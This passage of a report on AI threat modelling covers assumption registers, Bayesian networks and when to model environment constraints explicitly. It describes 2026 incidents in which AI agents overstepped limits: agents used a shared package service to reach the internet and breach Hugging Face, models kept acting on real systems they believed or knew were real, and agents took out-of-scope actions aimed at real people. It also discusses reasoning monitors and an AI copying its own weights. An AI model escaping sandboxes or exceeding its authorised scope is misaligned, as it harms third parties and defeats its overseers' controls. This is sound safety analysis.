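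Some of the claimed advantages of Bayesian networks over other methods are overstated. Jackson and colleagues write that Monte Carlo simulation typically requires established historical data, but SaferAI's cyber models use it with curves from experts. Bayesian networks need similar estimates when data is scarce. Their real advantages are that they show dependencies explicitly and let an analyst enter new evidence at any node.

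### Feedback loops and growing tables

The arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop, as Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper on open problems. This makes a sandbox awkward to model. Blocked network access may prompt the agent to look for another way out, and its attempt may then open that access. Drawing arrows from network access to the attempt and back would form a loop.

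An analyst can get round this by copying each node for each point in time. The network's state before an attempt then influences the attempt, which influences the network's state afterwards. Calculating the 0.65% figure for a route that stays open requires this kind of model, because each run depends on what happened in earlier ones. The copies make the model larger, especially if the staff respond to attempts and the agent responds to the staff.

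The probability tables grow quickly too. A node with four yes-or-no parents needs 16 rows, and one with ten needs 1,024. No expert can give 1,024 careful answers about a single variable. For the ten-parent node, a noisy gate needs only 11 numbers, one for each parent plus the leak, but it assumes that each cause acts independently of the others.

The assumption that parameters are independent is doubtful for AI. Jackson and colleagues expect an AI model that is good at writing malware to also be good at avoiding detection. They also note that the number of possible pairwise dependencies rises from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten. A common parent, such as a node for the agent's overall strength, can represent many of these dependencies. This takes much less work than estimating every pair, but it doesn't account for AI models with uneven skills.

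Existing networks often use nodes that allow only success or failure, so an attacker who steals half the records has to count as one or the other. Networks also need regular updates to both the diagram and the probabilities. If the company gives its agent an email tool, changing the probabilities for the relay is not enough, because the diagram has no node for the agent's new route.

### The assumption register

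A company that can't maintain a network can still keep an *assumption register*, a list of the conditions on which its threat model depends. The register holds more than the written list that Leveson proposes. Jackson and colleagues describe a system that also records the evidence for each assumption and the confidence in it, so that analysts can see which assumptions new information may have overturned. For environment constraints, each entry also needs an owner and an event that triggers a review.

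An illustrative register for the coding agent might contain these entries:

| Constraint | Evidence | Confidence | Owner | Review when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relay forwards only package requests. | It passed a test that finds 90% of planted faults. | 0.2% chance that it is open | Network engineer | Anyone edits the relay. |
| No temporary connection is open. | The staff handbook forbids them, but nobody has looked for one. | Unknown | Sandbox manager | A team asks for faster downloads. |
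| The test machines hold no working passwords. | A program scans the disks every night. | High for common formats, low for others | Security team | An engineer copies new files onto a test machine. |
| The agent cannot open a route itself. | It failed in 3,000 trial attempts. | Less than 0.1% per attempt | Head of testing | The company changes the model or its tools. |

The register makes weak evidence easy to see. The second constraint depends on a rule that nobody has checked, so "unknown" is a better entry than an invented percentage. A quick scan for open connections would probably improve the threat model more than another test of the relay.

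The figure in the last row comes from a short calculation. If the true success rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The trials are therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is lower, provided they are independent and the agent tries as hard in them as it would elsewhere. They are not evidence about a stronger agent, so a change of model triggers a review.

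A constraint's owner should be able to find out when it changes and have the authority to stop the runs if it fails. The network engineer may be a poor choice of owner for the relay if five colleagues can edit its settings without telling anyone. In that case, the company has to either restrict who can edit the settings or set the relay to alert the owner after every change.

It can also help to add a column showing how the result changes if a constraint fails. If the relay fails, the modelled risk rises from 0.18% to 86%. If the agent could no longer download packages, work would slow down, but the risk of theft might not rise. The relay's owner should therefore get priority for the testing budget.

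The workshop participants did not agree on how often to update risk models. They generally preferred responding to substantive changes, such as a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a core assumption, to relying on a fixed schedule alone. This is sensible, but an event can trigger a review only if somebody notices it. If there is a 0.5% chance each week that an unreported edit opens the relay, then four weeks after the passed test the chance of an open network is back up to about 2.2%, slightly higher than before the test. The entry for the relay should therefore also have an expiry date, in this case less than a month after the test.

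## Evidence on how the environment changes outcomes

Most of the coding agent's figures so far are invented, because few real measurements exist of how much the environment matters. A few experiments show how people or AI models perform under particular conditions. In summer 2026, three organisations also reported that AI agents had exceeded limits their testers relied on.

### Novices in a real laboratory

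Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those tests mostly measure a model's knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead tested what people could do with a model's help.

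The study had 153 participants with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. At random, 77 were assigned to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence.

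Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly be from about 1.6% to 17%. The trial's result is therefore too imprecise to justify entering "no uplift" in a risk model.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a separate panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from the observed 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

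More detailed measures suggest that AI gave a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

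Hong and colleagues treat the top of that range as a likely ceiling on the average effect. A threat model can use that ceiling, but only for an average novice with AI from mid-2025. They advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools make fewer of the errors that held participants back. No comparable trial appears to have used models from 2026.

The trial is fairly good evidence that skill is a separate constraint from access to equipment and materials, because all 153 participants had both and only nine finished. The models did not reliably make up for missing hands-on skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that participants needed to see the work done. The AI group also found the models less helpful in the eighth week than in the second.

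The trial cannot measure how much equipment matters, because every participant had it. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. To compare the two constraints, researchers would need to vary equipment as well as access to AI. The trial estimates the chance that a novice with a laboratory completes the work. An analyst could multiply this by the chance of getting a laboratory, but someone able to set one up is probably not a typical novice.

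### Networks that nobody defends

Cybersecurity researchers can test AI models directly, without recruiting novices. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks called *cyber ranges* and measures whether AI agents can carry out a complete attack on them. AISI estimates that one 32-step range, The Last Ones, would take a person about 20 hours. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts.

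A later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the two models on The Last Ones, because two equally capable models with nine successes between them would differ by three or more about 37% of the time.

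The ranges are easier than many real networks. AISI notes that they have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that an agent is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The agent also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The six in ten is a conditional probability, and an analyst has to supply the conditions. Suppose an attacker gets into a company's network 20% of the time, and the company's staff fail to notice an intruder in time in 40% of cases. The chance of a successful attack would then be

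0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 4.8%.

The ranges don't measure the first and last terms. Defenders would probably also lower the middle term, since an agent that has to avoid alarms can't always take the quickest route. But for a small company with no security staff, 0.6 may be a reasonable figure for the stage after an attacker gets inside.

AISI plans to build ranges with active defenders, partly because models are becoming too good at undefended ranges for the scores to tell the models apart. In the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, the amount by which defences lowered scores varied by model. Until AISI has results from the new ranges, analysts can't reliably estimate how far to lower a score from an undefended range to account for defences.

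### The same model in different software

An AI model's measured capability also depends on its *harness*, the software that gives the model a task, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same OpenAI model:

| Harness | What the model keeps as it plays | Score | Cost of the test |
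|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The second harness nearly eliminated the model's failures and made the test cheaper. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Memory therefore mattered more in this test than the model's reasoning effort on each move.

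OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same two settings, retained reasoning and condensed conversations. Both comparisons change the two settings together, so they don't show how much each contributes.

Scores from different harnesses are easy to confuse. Many reports, including one by The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. In the same harness, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's, rather than the 13 times that comparison suggests.

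A threat model that relied on the 62.7% score would seriously underestimate what Astra can do for a user with the better harness. The result comes from puzzle games and may not carry over to cyberattacks, and the gap might be much smaller on tasks that don't require a long memory. But a test report that gives a score without describing the harness omits a factor that can change the result by 37 percentage points. If an attacker can choose the harness, the evaluator should test with the best one available.

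### Three incidents in 2026

The incidents below all happened during tests of AI models' hacking skills, with the usual safeguards against misuse reduced or switched off.

| Tests | What the testers assumed | What was true | Consequence | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Agents could not reach the internet or one another. | A shared package service let them do both. | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research infrastructure. | OpenAI stopped the tests, locked down the models involved and removed the package service from the test environment. |
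| Anthropic, from April 2026 | The test machines had no internet access. | They did, because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation company. | Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems. | Anthropic paused the tests and now asks testers to verify isolation before each evaluation. |
| AISI, 25–28 July 2026 | Agents with internet access would keep to the exercise. | Some went beyond it. | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, some directed at real people. AISI knows of no resulting harm. | AISI declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovery. |

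### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's sandbox was much like the coding agent's. An internal service fetched software packages from the internet so that the agents would not need their own connection. In July, agents used that service to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents first reached the internet through the package service on 26 May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June, an alert led other staff to the agents' activity, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test run. After the package service failed on 4 July, OpenAI closed the routes to the internet that it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios'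 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this history as a failure to act on several warnings.

The failed repair is the most useful part of the case for a modeller, because closing a known route made the network safer but revealed little about routes nobody had found. In fault-tree terms, OpenAI had removed one input to an OR gate, but other inputs were missing from the diagram. The company now uses its own models to test isolation continuously, reasoning that small, unrelated changes can reopen a gap.

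The agents also shared what they found. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These findings undermine any calculation that treats each run's chance of success as independent, because one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others.

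Impossible tasks played a large part. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. An analyst could easily leave out this feature of the environment, and checking whether tasks have solutions may take less work than strengthening a sandbox.

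OpenAI names cheating by looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR gives a slightly different explanation, that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They thought it would check how they had found their answers, but OpenAI's version did not. Many already had an answer that would have passed, so the attack did not improve their scores. An analyst who assumed that agents break rules only when they benefit from it would have missed this scenario.

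Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. These were live systems that OpenAI describes as hardened, so the breach is partial evidence on the question left open by the tests on AISI's ranges. But the attack involved hundreds of cooperating agents, and a single agent's chance of success may be much lower. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two a day later.

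OpenAI has since required automated monitoring of the agents' reasoning in all training and evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Responders are supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it made the estimate after studying the incident and using what it learned to improve its monitoring methods, so a different kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test of the monitors.

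METR's report does not confirm these corrections. The earlier warnings and the planned repairs were outside the investigation's scope, so the evidence for both comes from OpenAI alone. The investigators, including one from the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR reports that any redaction important to the conclusions is noted in the text.

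### How the set-up changed the agents' behaviour

After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during the same hacking exercises. OpenAI found that this propensity can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model works in ChatGPT's normal harness with its usual standing instructions. The harness can therefore change what a model tends to do, in addition to what it is able to do, as seen on ARC-AGI-3.

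A hundredfold reduction would greatly lower the coding agent's risk. In the event tree, the agent attempted something outside its task in 1% of runs, which gave an 86% chance of at least one theft in 1,000 runs. If it did so in 0.01% of runs, the chance would be about 2%. An analyst who applied the propensity measured in a bare test environment to ordinary use would therefore greatly overstate the risk. Applying the ordinary-use figure to a bare test environment would be more dangerous, because it would understate the risk. It is not safe to assume a hundredfold reduction for every model, since "can fall" describes a favourable result.

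OpenAI reports a related test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This may reflect a real improvement in the model, but OpenAI does not say whether Astra also lacked those safeguards. If Astra had them, the set-up could explain much of the difference, since a hundredfold reduction would lower Sol's rate to about 0.5%. A result of zero also means little without the number of attempts.

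### Anthropic's open connection

The connection was already open, so Anthropic's models did not have to break out of anything. The earliest incidents date from April, but the company found them only on 24 July, a day after it began reviewing old tests in response to OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

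Because of the false assumption, the testers saw no need to watch for internet traffic, and the models' instructions said they had no internet access. The models therefore had some reason to treat real companies as part of the simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends phrasing such limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions of the test. In threat-model terms, an order withholds a permission instead of making a claim about an affordance, so it remains valid if the connection turns out to be open.

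The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The most recent, an unreleased research model, stopped, although later than Anthropic would have liked. It is encouraging that the most recent model was the one that stopped, but the models were doing different exercises, and Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

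Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now wants testers to verify the sandbox, confirm that each exercise can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. Its own monitor can block an escape attempt before it takes effect. These measures seem well matched to the causes, since an open connection would now go undetected only if both a check and a monitor missed it. As of 31 August, the company was still analysing the incidents and planning an independent review by METR.

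### AISI's runs with the internet on

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. None of them broke out of its sandboxes, but some violated another constraint, the intended scope of the exercise. Scientific American reports that AISI found 19 actions outside that scope, in ten of 122 runs across seven models. In the most serious case, an agent tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept its code as part of an attack, but the maintainer refused.

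Models went out of scope in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 4% to 15%. The rate differed greatly between models. AISI attributes 17 of the out-of-scope actions to Mythos 5 and the other two, both from a single run, to GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine runs. If the 122 runs were divided equally, each model would have had about 17, and Mythos 5 would have gone out of scope in about half of its runs. The real split may be different, but 8.2% is clearly a poor estimate for any particular model.

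It is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, according to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes. This affects the choice of safeguard, because clearer instructions might stop an agent that is confused about where the exercise ends, but probably not one that knows and continues anyway. Blocking unapproved websites would help in both cases.

The human maintainer was a safeguard that AISI did not control. The maintainer's refusal to accept the code is one reason the incident did no known harm, but a less careful maintainer might have accepted it. An analyst should therefore record the attempt and its outcome separately, because the absence of harm is weak evidence of how often agents will try.

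### Why there is no general failure rate

A single failure is enough to reject a model in which isolation always holds, but an analyst cannot use these incidents to decide whether the chance of an open network is 0.2%, 2% or 20%.

The cases are not a random sample. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed a breach, and an organisation that has never searched has nothing to report. Victims can't report breaches they don't notice. All three sets of tests also gave capable models hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, which probably makes failures more likely than in ordinary use. The first two biases hide failures and the last makes them more common, so it isn't clear whether a rate calculated from these cases would be too low or too high.

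The two rates are also based on different kinds of runs. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 0.004%, and AISI found ten among 122, or about 8%. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but all of AISI's runs had internet access by design. Anthropic reviewed runs in which Claude could have obtained access, and has not reported how many had an open connection. If 600 did, the rate among those would be 1%, and if 60,000 did, it would be 0.01%.

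METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but they shared one package service. The number of agents therefore measures how many could exploit a weakness rather than how many independent chances the isolation had to fail. The probability that isolation fails is better measured per sandbox or shared service. Anthropic's new check before each evaluation could supply such a figure if testers recorded how many environments they checked and how many had an open connection.

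## When constraints should be modelled explicitly

*Explicit modelling* of a constraint means at least naming it in the threat model. The analyst can also calculate the result for several values of the constraint, or give each value a probability. Most objections to explicit modelling apply only to the probabilities. For example, the 2026 incidents show that isolation can fail but not how often. This makes it hard to assign a probability, but the analyst can still include the network in the risk model.

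### Reasons to include the environment

A claim such as "this agent has a 0.2% chance of causing a theft" is true of at most one set-up, because another team may run the same agent with access to live records and a permanent administrator password. Jackson and colleagues warn that analysts who ignore how AI systems, attackers and defences interact can overestimate or underestimate risk.

Many safeguards also work by changing the environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for AI systems that knowingly act against their developer's intent. The company would try to train out this behaviour, but would also treat the AI system as an untrusted insider and limit what it can access. If the threat model has no variable for the system's access, an analyst can't show how much those limits reduce the risk, and a manager looking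 for savings may remove them.

Finally, nobody can check an unstated constraint when conditions change. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, describes the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which released a toxic gas in 1984. A refrigeration unit was supposed to keep the chemical at a safe temperature. When the plant turned the unit off, probably to save money, it also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning. A written note that the alarm setting assumed working refrigeration might have made somebody object. But an audit two years earlier had listed many of the plant's faults, and the company did not make sure they were fixed.

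### Reasons to leave it out

Data on most constraints is sparse, and participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that it justifies more detailed models. Extra detail can give "a false sense of accuracy". Leveson gives the example of the lithium-ion battery in the Boeing 787. One kind of battery failure was assumed to happen once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the assumed rate.

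Each new parameter may also depend on all the others. With n parameters, each one can pair with n − 1 others, and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2.

SaferAI's annual-risk formula has four factors, which form six pairs that could be dependent. Adding six environment constraints would raise the number of pairs to 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling dependencies can introduce further numbers so uncertain that they defeat the purpose.

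A worst-case assumption avoids both problems and may be safer. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research should bound the worst outcomes instead of reporting average performance. The relevant harms are fat-tailed, meaning that rare extreme events matter far more than one would guess from a typical year, and they depend partly on adversaries. Shah and colleagues add that developers cannot wait for severe harms to occur before deciding how to prevent them.

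The remaining objection is that the developer's network rules, account checks and monitors do not constrain anyone who copies an AI model by downloading its public *weights* (trained parameters) or stealing private ones.

### Naming a constraint without giving it a number

The shortage of data and the growth in pairs are good reasons to avoid assigning many probabilities, but an analyst can still name constraints, because a constraint with a fixed value adds no pairs. If an analyst names six constraints, fixes five and gives one a probability, SaferAI's formula has five parameters and therefore 10 pairs, instead of the 45 it would have if all six had probabilities.

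Carlucci and colleagues write constraints as requirements that an engineer can test. If an AI system has more permissions than its task needs, the company must detect and revoke the extra ones before the system can use them. If the system has already used them and caused losses, the company must also undo the changes, including by cancelling any logins the system obtained and removing any accounts it created. Neither requirement contains a probability. The company can test the first by giving the coding agent an unnecessary permission in a drill and timing how long somebody takes to revoke it.

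A constraint left as a fixed assumption can still hide most of the risk. For the coding agent, the chance of a theft in 1,000 runs was about 0.2% if the network started out closed and 86% if it was open throughout. The open case contributes more to the total as soon as

P(open) × 86% > P(closed) × 0.2%,

which happens when the chance of an open network is above roughly 1 in 430. A company that reports only the 0.2% is therefore implicitly claiming to be very sure of its relay. The same comparison works for any fixed assumption. If the chance that it fails, multiplied by the risk when it fails, exceeds the risk in the report, the report covers the smaller part of the problem.

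### When a worst case is useless

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that when assessors combine probability with severity, and treat the severity of an existential catastrophe as effectively infinite, even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. An AI system in a locked laboratory then gets the same score as one that runs a power grid, provided neither probability is exactly zero. The paper recommends assessing risk in context and applying the principle from British safety regulation that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company applying this principle has to compare the cost of each further safeguard with the amount of risk it would remove, and the company can't estimate that amount from a model in which every safeguard has already failed.

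The same problem arises with smaller harms. If an analyst assumes that the coding agent has an open network, a working password, live records and nobody watching, then repairing the relay or hiring more staff to monitor the agent has no effect in the model. The analysis may show that the company shouldn't run the agent, but not how to run it more safely.

Overcaution also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues note that policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that don't work, although waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. *Epistemic Norms* holds up nuclear regulation as an example. Besides considering worst cases, nuclear regulators require several layers of defence, continually audit the assumptions behind a safety case and quantify the remaining risk with explicit uncertainty.

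A worst-case assumption is most useful when the result is still acceptable, because the analysis can then stop. It is also useful for one or two poorly understood constraints while the analyst varies the others. For example, the analyst could assume an open network and compare the benefit of deleting the password with that of faster alerts.

### When the weights leave the developer

The objection about copies is correct for limits that the developer enforces. Suppose an AI model has a 0.1% chance per year of enabling a serious attack on the developer's service and a 5% chance in criminal hands, and that there is a 2% chance that criminals have stolen the weights at the start of the year. The total risk is

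0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.2%.

About half of this risk comes from the stolen copy. If the developer halved the risk on its own service, the total would fall by only a quarter. If the developer published the weights, the risk would be about 5% regardless of the filters on its service, and the developer could not recall the copies.

Protection of the weights is therefore an environment constraint, and all the developer's other limits depend on it. Shah and colleagues want few people to be able to access the weights on their own authority, and want staff to do their ordinary work through protected interfaces. They also consider a case in which a misaligned AI system recruits a criminal to help it copy its own weights out. An analyst who treats theft only as the work of outsiders would miss that route.

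But other constraints still apply to a stolen copy. The thief needs computers powerful enough to run it, the target has its own defences, and a biological attack requires a laboratory. Threat modellers should state who enforces each constraint and whether it would still apply to someone with a copy of the weights.

### Constraints that an adversary can change

Some constraints fail because somebody is trying to make them fail. Ten years of a lock holding against passers-by is little evidence that it would hold against a locksmith, who might open it in ten minutes. An AI agent may find a flaw in the relay or persuade an engineer to open a connection.

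If the threat actor can remove a constraint, the scenario should include removing it as a step. "The network is closed" then becomes "the agent has to open the network", and the analyst can assess what skills, time and help this would take.

Tests can provide some evidence about such a step if the testers are strong enough. Shah and colleagues recommend giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in far more effort. They also want testers to be independent of the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. They say such tests can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The threat model might therefore record a result such as "three specialists who knew the design failed to get out in two weeks",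 without converting it to a percentage.

### Constraints that weaken over time

Other constraints weaken without an adversary. Leveson argues that most major accidents follow a gradual move towards higher risk, as organisations relax their safeguards under conflicting goals. The Bhopal plant was losing money, and cost cuts affected refrigeration, maintenance, training and staffing together. This closely resembles the correlated drift that Carlucci and colleagues describe.

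An old measurement also becomes misleading. Suppose an inspection finds that 2% of sandboxes have an unapproved connection, and routine exceptions double that share every six months. After a year the share is 8%, so a risk model that still uses 2% understates it by a factor of four. Experts may not correct the error because, as Leveson notes, people find slow, cumulative causes harder to imagine than dramatic ones and judge them less likely.

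Stix and colleagues expect this kind of weakening across society. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will probably continue to become more capable.
2. Companies and governments will gain more by giving them wider access and permissions, including in high-stakes settings, and competition will make restraint difficult.
3. Society will therefore probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could obtain for itself, enough access and capability to cause loss of control if something triggers it.
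4. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", an unforeseen fault in a system whose goals are as intended. Nobody can show in advance that neither will ever occur.
5. As a precaution, society should assume that loss of control will eventually follow, unless safeguards continually hold it off.

The second step is the most useful for a threat model. Pressure to get work done mostly widens permissions, so an estimate that leaves out this trend will probably be too low, which is a good reason to record how permissions have changed over the past year.

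The later steps are weaker. Stix and colleagues give no likelihoods and describe their pathways as theoretical and partly speculative. "Eventually" could also describe very different risks. With a constant 1% chance per year, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 69 years, while with a constant 0.01% it takes nearly 7,000. If the chance started at 1% and halved every year, the cumulative chance would never exceed 2%, so a risk that never disappears may still never cause a disaster.

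By definition, a trigger is enough to cause loss of control in a state of vulnerability, so the fifth step follows almost automatically from the third and fourth. But many malfunctions would not be enough. Stix and colleagues give the example of an early language model that, when asked about an odd string of characters, explained the word "distribute". This response was unforeseen but harmless, and a threat model would need several more steps between such a fault and loss of control.

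Pressure can also make companies more restrictive. After the 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their test environments. It is unclear how long such restraint lasts once the publicity fades, so a company should measure its own permissions rather than assume they will grow or shrink.

### A decision rule

Naming a constraint takes one line, recalculating the result for another value takes a little longer, and a defensible probability may require months of inspections. It therefore makes sense to take these steps in order and stop when the decision is clear:

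1. *Always name a constraint on which the conclusion depends.* To find out whether it does, the analyst removes the constraint from the model and sees whether the conclusion changes.
2. *Vary the constraint if plausible values would change the decision.* If none would, a fixed value is enough.
3. *Assign a probability only if evidence can support one.*
4. *Otherwise use the worst case* for that constraint.

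The US nuclear regulator takes a similar approach in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), which covers probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). Under this guidance, analysts compare results with the regulator's acceptance guidelines and identify the assumptions that matter for that comparison. The guidance also includes a check for conservative bias and suggests monitoring and corrective action to help deal with what the assessment leaves out.

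The second step depends on what counts as plausible. Leveson warns that people may judge an event impossible because they can't think how it could happen. It is therefore safer to take the range of values from what the equipment allows. For example, a relay can forward all traffic, so "open" is a plausible value even if nobody can explain how the setting would change.

For the third step, the evidence only has to be good enough for the decision. Suppose the company accepts a risk of theft of up to 1% per 1,000 runs. With risks of 0.2% for a closed network and 86% for an open one, the decision changes when the chance of an open network reaches

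(1% − 0.2%) / (86% − 0.2%) ≈ 0.93%.

The company therefore only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 0.93%. If about 320 inspections of similar set-ups found no faults, it could be 95% confident that the chance is below that threshold. A company with three sandboxes can't collect that much evidence from inspections alone, so it should assume an open network until it has a better test.

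How strong the evidence must be also depends on the purpose of the estimate. Jackson and colleagues suggest that deciding whether a risk is tolerable may need conservative, upper-bound estimates, while rougher estimates may be enough for ranking safeguards. Two models can give different estimates of annual damage but still show the same repair reducing it most. A probability estimate too poorly supported to justify running the agent may therefore still help the company choose between two repairs.

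### Four constraints

| Constraint | Would plausible values change the decision? | Can evidence support a probability? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | Yes | Yes for relay faults, with enough inspections; not yet for a new agent's skill at escaping | Probability where there is evidence; otherwise assume an open network |
| Sensitive-data access | Yes | Seldom needed, because the company can look | Compare live and invented records; assume live ones where nobody has looked |
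| Computing power | Not for the theft; yes if the agent copies itself | Not for someone who steals the weights | Set and test a spending cap; assume a thief has enough |
| Attacker's laboratory access | Yes, for some decisions | Hardly | Assume a laboratory when deciding on release; vary access when comparing controls on supplies |

*Network access* needs two entries because engineers can misconfigure a relay and the agent can open a route itself. Inspections can show how often misconfiguration happens, and those figures remain useful when the company installs a new agent. The chance that the agent opens a route depends on the agent, so the company needs new trials for each one. Until it has run them, it should assume that the new agent can open a route, and keep real passwords and records away from it.

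*Sensitive-data access* mainly affects how much damage a theft would do. The company can choose whether to allow this access, so assigning it a probability adds little. If the company replaces the customer records with invented ones, an open network can no longer lead to the theft of the real ones. The difficult part is finding forgotten copies, such as a file of real records that an engineer used to investigate a bug. If nobody has searched a test machine, the analyst should assume that it holds live data.

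The rule applies to individual scenarios rather than to a whole system, because a limit on *computing power* can matter in one scenario and not in another. Copying customer records takes very little computing, so no realistic limit would prevent the theft. If the agent starts copies of itself on the company's cloud account, a spending cap determines how many it can run, and the company can test several caps. The cap does not affect a thief who runs stolen weights on other machines. The thief's budget is unknown, so the analyst should assume it is sufficient.

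*An attacker's laboratory access* depends on people the analyst can't examine. The trial with novices in a fully equipped laboratory gives some evidence of how often people with a laboratory succeed, but not of how many would-be attackers could get one. A developer deciding whether to release a model should therefore assume that the attacker has a laboratory. If the model gives no meaningful help even then, the developer doesn't need to estimate access.

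A government considering stricter checks on people who buy laboratory equipment would be wrong to assume that every attacker already has a laboratory, because the checks would then appear to achieve nothing. It should compare attackers with no laboratory, a makeshift one and a professional one to see when the checks would stop an attack. It should also consider whether an AI model could help an attacker get round the checks.

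## Choosing and combining methods with limited resources

An analyst needs a threat model before applying the rule for constraints. Methods for building one take anywhere from an afternoon to most of a year, and few companies have the resources to use them all, so most have to choose.

### The methods side by side

The effort ratings below are rough judgements for a system about the size of the coding agent's sandbox.

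| Method | Question | Inputs | Skills | Output | Effort | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
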